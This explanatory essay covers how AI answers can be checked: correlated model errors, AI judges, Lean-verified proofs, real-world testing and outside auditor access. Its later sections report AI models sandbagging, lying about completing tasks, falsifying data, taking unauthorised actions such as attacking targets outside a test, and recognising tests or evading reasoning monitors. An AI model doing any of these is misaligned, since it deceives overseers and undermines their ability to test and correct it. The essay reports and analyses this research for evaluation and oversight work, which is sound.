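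Asking more assistants helps less than people might expect. Suppose five assistants estimate how long a drug will stay in a patient's body, and each is typically off by 10 hours. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of the five estimates is typically off by 10/√5, or about 4.5 hours. If the errors of each pair of assistants have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically off by about 8.2 hours, because averaging can't remove the error they share.

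The textbook correction for questions built from one template works for systems too, and gives an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of systems and r is the correlation between their errors. Five systems with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent systems. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula to studies of human voting from 1989 and 1992. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand systems would count as fewer than 1.7 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same limit for panels of AI judges.

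Correlations this high are common. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models (GPT-4o, a Claude and a Gemini) on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth about 1.9 to 2.5. Some shared error is unavoidable for both people and models, because everyone is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human figures come from earlier research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

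*Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and, using a different calculation, estimated that together they were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters. Errors were more strongly correlated within a family of models (0.67) than between families (0.53), so choosing models from different families helps a little.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, which means working out a rough figure for a quantity that is hard to look up. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around its typical answer, so averaging many of them removed the scatter but not the error in the typical answer. Averaging across models reduced that error by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.65, whereas unrelated errors would have given a factor of 2.8 to 3.9. The correlation between two models'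 errors averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 when a few questions with enormous answers had less influence.

Faulty answer keys could make models' errors look more alike than they are. If the key is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right answer, and the researchers will count that as a shared mistake. This could explain part of the trend that Kim and Goel found among accurate models. It doesn't explain much of the shared error in the estimation study, where removing the 5.5% of questions with suspected mistakes in their answers changed the shared error by only about 5%.

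Majority voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On some of them, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, so even a unanimous vote would have been wrong.

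Voting works better when a question has many possible wrong answers. If five assistants each calculate a dose of 137.5 mg, they are unlikely to have reached that figure through unrelated mistakes, but such mistakes could easily lead them all to the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The pharmacist should therefore ask for the dose itself rather than whether a proposed dose is right. The assistants could still all be using the same wrong formula, so it would be better still to have one of them work from the hospital's own drug reference.

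### Judges that share the mistake

The pharmacist could also show the second assistant the first one's answer and ask whether it is correct. But an AI judge tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the effect by grading models against a judge model's answers instead of the correct ones. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly. The overrating was often largest for models from the judge's own developer.

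Goel and colleagues had nine judge models decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, scored against known answers, Llama did better, with 51% correct compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

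Across all the judges, scores rose with how similar a model's mistakes were to the judge's own, regardless of who had developed the model. Some of this was justified, since the more similar models were often more accurate, but the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A hospital that uses a third company's model as the judge therefore avoids the bias towards a developer's own models, but not the bias towards models with similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure the errors each judge makes when scoring each model.

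### Looking for contradictions

A pharmacist with only one AI assistant can ask it related questions and look for contradictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2024) for cases where nobody knows the right answer. In their tests, a chess program gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. A model asked to decide on bail granted it only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

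You can tell that at least one of the two chess evaluations is wrong without knowing who would win the game. Sometimes a contradiction also shows the minimum size of the error. If an assistant puts a patient's risk of bleeding at 30%, and in another conversation puts the chance of no bleeding at 80%, the two figures add up to 110% instead of 100%, so at least one must be off by 5 points or more. The pharmacist can't tell which one, and both could be much further off.

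These checks take a few extra questions, and Goel and colleagues recommend them for AI judges. But the rule behind a check has to be right. Patients with failing kidneys often need a larger dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, so someone who assumes that weaker kidneys never call for a larger dose might wrongly conclude that the assistant's answers are inconsistent.

Consistent answers can be false. An assistant that has learned the wrong strength for a medicine may use that figure in every conversation, and all its doses will then agree with one another. Jason Wang's theorem about calibration relies on the same point. A developer could also train a model to avoid contradictions without making it more accurate, and users would then lose contradictions as a useful warning sign.

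### Answers that carry their own proof

For some questions, a reader can check the answer without relying on any AI system's judgement. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. For example, to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, a mathematician writes them as 2m and 2n and shows that their sum is 2(m + n). In a formal proof, the author also spells out why each step is allowed, including the rule of arithmetic that turns 2m + 2n into 2(m + n).

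Mathematicians often write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, from agreed assumptions called *axioms*, or from results it has already checked. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel is a very different sort of program from a language model. It applies fixed rules literally and makes no statistical guesses, so using it to check a language model's proof isn't circular.

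On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Anthropic's Claude and is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read through. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers from the communities around Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, checked four conditions.

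| Condition | How they checked it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is right | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version | A proof of something other than the Riemann hypothesis |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Missing or broken parts |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's | An easier theorem under the same name |
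| The proof is valid | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it | A gap in the reasoning, or a bug in one checker |

An author could also cheat by adding the desired result as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed every assumption behind the proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the checks with Anthropic's own Claude Code, but the verdicts come from the checking programs, which anybody can run without Claude. The fastest took 3 minutes 15 seconds on a computer running 64 threads (streams of instructions) at once. It needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than most laptops have but well within a university's means.

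The checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike of newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

Running several independently written checkers reduces the risk, because they are unlikely to share a bug, whereas language models can make the same mistakes because they have training data in common. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a false result, as long as standard set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checkers on an exported copy containing only the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

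A reader can therefore believe the theorem without trusting Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic, but may still not understand it. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admitted to releasing the complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

#### Whether the theorem says what people think it says

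No checker can verify that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, people could check this fairly easily. The statement in Mathlib is a single line, which states that every zero of the zeta function, except those at the negative even whole numbers, has real part exactly 1/2. (It also excludes the input 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one.) Specialists had carefully vetted that line and the definitions behind it.

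The risk is much greater when an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. In the correct version, there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every other point y. In a careless translation, for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of this, although it doesn't show that a maximum exists. Another version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false. That mistake is less dangerous, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would alert the author.

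Such errors are not rare. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* found a change of meaning in 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) had an AI agent translate 227 statements into Lean. Of these, 198 compiled, but only 131 passed the test for preserving the original meaning. The agent used Lean's error messages to repair its translations, and some repairs produced valid code by changing the theorem. Other mistakes came from Lean's conventions. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so one translated statement about groups of matrices also covered a set containing only the zero matrix, which is not a group of the intended kind.

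Some files that compile contain no theorem. In the first run reported in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), all five of the system's translations were empty files, which Lean accepted because they contained no errors. After the researchers required a proper definition, the system could still pass the test by defining a mathematical property as simply "true". *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) calls reliable AI translation into formal mathematics a major open problem.

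A reader should therefore ask who wrote the formal statement and who has compared it with the original claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by mathematicians who use Lean, describes the tests that the Riemann proof later passed. It notes that nobody had yet applied these tests systematically to OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

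The rest of those manuscripts need human readers. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about those without Lean code.

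Formal proof can be of some help to the pharmacist. A company could prove that its software always multiplies a patient's weight by the right number of milligrams per kilogram. But if a nurse enters the weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the software will still multiply correctly, and the dose will be more than twice as large as it should be.

### Answers tested against the world

For most questions in medicine and engineering, somebody has to try the answer out. The cost and the wait vary enormously.

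| Type of answer | Cost of a test | Wait | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | Very little once someone has written the tests | Seconds to hours | The tests miss the case that fails, or the system passes by reward hacking |
| Protein or drug candidate | Materials, equipment and skilled staff | Days to months in the laboratory, years in patients | Success in the laboratory doesn't carry over to the body |
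| Forecast | Very little | Until the event happens or fails to happen | One outcome proves little, and people may act on the forecast |

A hospital could run a new dosing program on the records of 10,000 past patients and compare the results with the doses its pharmacists chose. This would take minutes, but if none of the patients was a premature baby, the program could still fail the first time it is used for one. The people who check the program should also write the tests. If the AI system that wrote the program also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, and the program will pass despite being wrong.

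#### Laboratory tests

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

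A laboratory can work with an 11% success rate because it can test the designs and keep the ones that bind. The same rate would be far too low for a pharmacist's assistant. If each design has an 11% chance of binding and the results are unrelated, testing 20 designs gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. At $100 a test, that would cost $2,000. If the 20 designs are all variations on one idea, they may all fail for the same reason, and the chance could be much lower. A binding test also doesn't show that a protein would make a good drug, because the protein may stick to other things or break down in the body.

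Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two candidates, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is good evidence that those two drugs block scarring in liver cells. It is weak evidence that Co-Scientist generally picks better drugs than an expert, because only five drugs were tested and Google DeepMind chose which example to report.

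Researchers can avoid the wait if they already have an unpublished result to check the answer against. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some drug-resistant bacteria spread between species. Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, and within two days it returned five explanations, with the team's own at the top. Checking the answer took little extra work because the team had already done the experiments. But an unpublished conclusion may still be easy to guess from published work, including the team's own earlier papers. The test also works only for questions that someone has already answered.

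Google DeepMind thinks that in most sciences AI systems now produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. Automated laboratories may help, but experiments that depend on growing cells will still take time. Outsiders will therefore see more untested scientific claims from AI systems, and should treat them as suggestions, however confident the system sounds.

#### Forecasts

Suppose an assistant says that a patient has an 80% chance of returning to hospital within a month. The hospital can record the forecast and score it later with the *Brier score*:

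Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the patient returns and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.04 if the patient returns and 0.64 if not, and lower is better. Neither result shows whether 80% was the right figure, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions fail one time in five. The hospital needs many forecasts to judge the assistant's calibration, and doing that again measures the system rather than checking one answer.

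Acting on a good forecast can make it look bad. If the hospital responds to the 80% forecast by sending a nurse every day, the patient may well stay at home. The forecast will then get a poor score, even though it was right about what would have happened without the nurse.

Researchers often save time by asking models to forecast events that have already happened, hoping that the outcomes were not in the training data. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a model gave a probability close to 0 or 100% on some of the 568 questions, which suggested that it already knew the outcome. The researchers repeated their analysis on 414 questions they considered clean. Forecasts recorded before the event don't have this problem, so outsiders should give them much more weight.

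### Questions with no cheap check

Some answers take much less work to check than to find. These include formal proofs of a well-vetted statement, programs with thorough tests, many simple facts, and citations. To check a citation, a user can open the paper and see whether it says what the assistant claims.

Even checks that take little effort add up in a long answer. If a report makes 200 claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 13%, assuming the errors are unrelated. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim on the tenth page can make a whole document worthless, and that finding it may take an expert.

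Advice is much harder to check. Suppose the assistant recommends that a patient stop taking a blood thinner before an operation. If the patient does well, nobody knows whether continuing the drug would have been just as safe. If the patient does badly, the advice may still have been sensible. A hospital could give the assistant's advice to half its patients, chosen at random, and compare the two groups. It would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious bleeding from 2% to 1%. The trial would test the assistant's advice in general, not its advice to this patient, and the company might well have updated the assistant before the trial ended.

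Questions of judgement may have no agreed answer to check against. Experienced pharmacists can disagree about whether better sleep is worth a small extra risk of falls for a patient of 85. A panel of them can say whether they accept the assistant's reasoning, but that shows only whether the panel agrees with it. The best the pharmacist can do is check the parts that have answers, such as how much the drug raises the risk of falls. The pharmacist and the patient still have to weigh the risk against the benefit themselves.

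A company's claim that its assistant is safe is also hard to verify. One harmful answer disproves the claim that the assistant never gives harmful advice, but even thousands of harmless answers only show that the rate of harm is probably low on similar questions, and someone trying to misuse the assistant will look for questions the testers didn't think of. A formal proof could show that one component, such as the access control on the patient database, follows its specification, but nobody has yet written a specification of "harmful advice" precise enough for a proof-checker to use.

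## What outside testers learn from different levels of access

A hospital that tests the pharmacist's AI assistant can see only the questions and the answers. An invited tester may see much more, including the reasoning the model writes before it answers and the numbers it calculates while producing the answer. Extra access is most useful for checking safety claims, because a system can behave well in a test for reasons that its answers don't reveal.

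The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, asks developers to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to clarify this by classifying the kinds of access a tester could get.

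| What the tester gets | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | How often does the system give a wrong or harmful answer to questions like these? |
| Versions without safeguards | Is the model unable to do the task, or does it only refuse? |
| Reasoning records | Did the model try and fail, and did it mention being tested? |
| Word probabilities | How close did it come to giving a different answer? |
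| Internal activations (the numbers a model calculates while processing a question) | Is there a sign of something the model didn't write down, such as that its answer is false? |
| Training information | What might the model have learned, and had it met the test questions? |
| Time | Does a surprising result survive a repeat, a repaired test or a new one? |

Access to word probabilities can save a tester a lot of work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering "yes" when someone asks whether a dangerous pair of drugs is safe. A tester who sees only answers must ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that "yes" at least once. A tester who also sees the probabilities can read off the 1% from a single run. This works less well if the model reasons before answering, because the chance of a "yes" then depends on the reasoning it has just written, which changes from run to run.

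Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The first is black-box access with basic information about the system. They count reasoning records and versions without safeguards as black-box access, since the tester still only reads what the model writes. The second level adds word probabilities and lets testers train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. The third adds full access to activations and a detailed breakdown of the training data. They match these levels to three standards in the Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), but this is their own interpretation of the Code.

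Even the first level of access comes with at least 20 working days, which the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Testers often get far less. Those who examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety. In a few days, testers can run existing tests, but they can rarely build new ones or find out why an old one failed.

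The developer may keep changing the model during a longer test. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Those results would overstate the released model's capabilities, which is a safer mistake than understating them.

Two testers of the same model may also get different access. METR could read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Apollo could not read it, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it later measured how often GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested.

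### Three audits with different resources

An auditor can learn more about a model by getting deeper access to it, asking it more questions, or analysing its answers with more computing power. Developers and auditors argue mostly about access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one of these resources can make up for another.

Goyal and colleagues simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. The number of adjustable parameters in the probe represented the auditor's computing power. Neural networks process input in a series of *hidden layers*. The researchers varied access by letting the probe see more of these layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They trained a probe on every combination of access, queries and size, then checked its results against the known answers.

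| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models audited** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| **Access** | Prediction, then the raw score behind it, then three hidden layers | The same | Reply, then word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
| **Queries** | 4 to 100 for each estimate | 1 to 1,400 for each model | 100 to 3,000 for each model |
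| **Parameters in the probe** | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

#### Estimating a fairness gap

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hospital program flagged 60% of men's prescriptions for review and 50% of women's, the gap would be 0.10. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

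We would expect this, because a fairness gap is a difference in the program's outputs. If an auditor compares its decisions on 50 male and 50 female patients, the standard error of the gap is about 0.10, which is as large as the gap itself. Checking more patients reduces that error, while looking inside the program doesn't help much.

#### Detecting manipulated responses

In the second task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor had sent. The probe had to detect these substitutions. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its *AUROC*, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

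A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score improved the probe's result by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05, probably because it retains traces of the input that later layers have lost. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so an auditor with full access could still miss many substitutions. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little, and a larger probe rarely helped.

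#### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing records in which Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models judged whether statements were true. The models had been told to answer honestly in some cases and to deceive in others. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

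Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. More examples helped most when the probe had no access to hidden layers.

| Average AUROC | 100 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

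An auditor with access to one hidden layer therefore did slightly better with 100 examples than an auditor without access to hidden layers did with 3,000. For Mistral, though, more examples could make up for the lack of access. With only the reply text, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral.

Charnock and colleagues argued that one kind of access generally can't replace another. The results of the manipulation task support this, because no number of queries helped a probe that was given only predictions. In lie detection, however, more data made up for much of the missing access. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules for audits specify access, data and computing power together, based on what the auditor is trying to find out.

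The probes did badly on new kinds of lies, which is the most important result for anyone who wants a general lie detector. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing. More data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help them detect lies told without such an instruction.

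The drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 makes the probe much less useful to an auditor. If its scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of lies means wrongly flagging about 2% of honest replies at 0.99 and about 75% at 0.67.

#### What small classifiers leave out

Each classifier in the first two tasks takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 900 parameters. The largest fairness probe was more than 200 times that size, and no outside auditor will have a probe that much larger than a frontier system. Goyal and colleagues also trained their probes on more than 1,000 similar models whose true behaviour they knew. Someone auditing a frontier system has only a few comparable models and usually doesn't know the true behaviour of any of them.

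The finding that fairness audits depend mainly on data should carry over to larger systems, because it follows from the definition of a fairness gap. The specific numbers probably won't carry over, so the result doesn't show that 100 queries are enough to tell whether a frontier developer has manipulated its responses. The probe's size is also a narrow measure of computing power, since it leaves out the computation needed to run the audited system, which can be the larger share for an agent that works for hours.

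The four language models are more realistic, but they are much less capable than today's frontier systems, and the study tested them for only one kind of problem. The small classifiers also can't recognise that they are being tested, an ability that increasingly affects tests of frontier systems.

### When a system recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's recognition that it is being tested. This matters only if it changes the system's behavior, because the test results may then be a poor guide to what the system does for customers.

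Suppose the pharmacist's assistant never invents a dose when it recognises a test, but invents one 4% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, the tester will measure

0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 4% = 2%

In ordinary use, where the assistant has no test to recognise, the rate would be 4%. The tester would also measure 2% if the assistant recognised 95% of the tests and invented doses 40% of the time in ordinary use. A tester who sees only the answers can't tell these cases apart, and asking more questions would only make the 2% estimate more precise. OpenAI says testers can treat results from a model that reasons about its grading much like results from a contaminated benchmark.

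Recognising that it is being tested can change a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and counted how often the model then acted covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. A tester with ordinary black-box access couldn't have made these edits.

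A model's behaviour can also look worse than it is when the model recognises that it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were simulated, the attacks are weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. The institute had not yet established whether this was the case.

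### GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores

Testers worry especially about *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If a system hid a dangerous ability this way, its developer could conclude that it needed fewer safeguards. In 2025, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose to avoid having its capabilities removed.

Apollo later tested GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published the results in that model's system card. In one test, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50%, and it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this type. But in 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to do badly, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognized the task as a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In some of these samples,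 the model explicitly called the task a sandbagging or deception test. When the model had no reason to do badly, the figure was 0%.

The high score is still some evidence, because GPT-5.5 also did well when it didn't mention the test. Even if all its wrong answers came from the 48% of samples with no written sign that it recognised the test, it would have got more than 99% of those samples right. But it may have recognised the test in some of them without saying so.

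The 0% suggests that the system recognized the test from the incentive to sandbag. That would be hard to fix, because a test for sandbagging has to give the system some reason to sandbag. Apollo's results therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 is less inclined to sandbag than GPT-5 or just better at recognizing the test.

GPT-5.5 still misbehaved in testing despite its evaluation awareness. When Apollo gave it an impossible programming task, it lied about completing the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Outsiders can put more weight on this finding than on the absence of sandbagging, because a model that behaves better when tested would probably lie at least as often in ordinary use.

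### Later models

Apollo found still more evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra. At the same reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples included a mention of being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and this rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But because of Astra's evaluation awareness and the short testing period, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned.

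OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by using real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step in a simulated workspace. Astra did something seriously unauthorised in 34 cases and Sol in 73. Astra's reasoning suggested it was aware of being tested in 9.6% of cases, a far lower rate than in Apollo's tests but higher than Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol.

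This is better evidence of an improvement than the data-falsification test, because the tasks were real and the comparison accounted for at least the awareness that the models put into words. But outsiders can't repeat it without records of OpenAI's internal work. The simulation was also imperfect. When an AI judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect simulation.

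All these figures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehaviour. Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

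Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed records of automated tests, and a judge model scored them. In 43% of the records, the judge linked internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The 43% can't be compared with Apollo's 41.1%, because the tests and the definition of awareness differed.

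As cheema points out, Anthropic says almost nothing about how awareness changed those choices. An outsider who knows only that awareness affected 43% of the records can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 would behave better or worse in ordinary use, or by how much.

### Whether internal signals reveal more than outputs

The clearest sign that outputs leave something out comes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Apollo reports that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found unexpressed awareness in 6.5%. A tester with only the reasoning records would have missed most of this awareness.

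Nobody can verify whether the model recognised the test in those cases, so it is hard to say how accurate the 6.5% is. The same problem would affect a lie detector used on a frontier system. Goyal and colleagues' probes performed very well on the kind of lie they were trained on but failed on some other kinds, and a tester without examples of those other kinds would not have discovered the failures.

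Earlier results on whether deeper access helps are also mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team with black-box access did not. Because the first team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison in which deception probes that read activations did only slightly better than black-box ones.

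Testers get more convincing evidence when they change an internal signal and observe the effect. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic did this. When researchers suppressed the model's internal activity associated with fake or suspicious situations, it mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained some but not all of the model's improvement. This is the kind of estimate cheema wants for Mythos 5.2.

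### The dispute over white-box access

Apollo argues that outside testers now need to do such experiments themselves. It says they should assume that frontier models always recognise tests and that this affects every black-box result. It also warns that safety training may stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal. Apollo therefore wants testers to have at least raw reasoning records, activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. If a developer can reduce a model's evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outside testers to be able to do the same.

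Apollo would benefit from this access, and its assumption about awareness is deliberately cautious, but its results still support the main point. Apollo could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and still couldn't draw a conclusion from the low rates of misbehaviour.

Apollo also wants the EU to treat access to activations as part of the state of the art. In January, Charnock and colleagues had placed full access to activations one level above the state of the art, because they knew of no outside tester who had tried it on a closed model. By that reasoning, developers could keep this access above the state of the art by not granting it.

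Companies resist giving testers more access mainly to protect trade secrets. Researchers can use word probabilities to work out a closed model's size and parts of its design, and a tester who works with several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. A leaked list of weaknesses, or a version of the model without safeguards, could also help attackers. Training data may contain personal information. Supervising testers also takes staff time and can delay a release.

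Some of these risks already exist, since Goyal and colleagues note that people can use ordinary paid access to copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data. A company that sells access to the public therefore has a weaker case for refusing similar access to a few vetted testers. But giving testers activations or versions without safeguards does add new risks, because the public never gets either.

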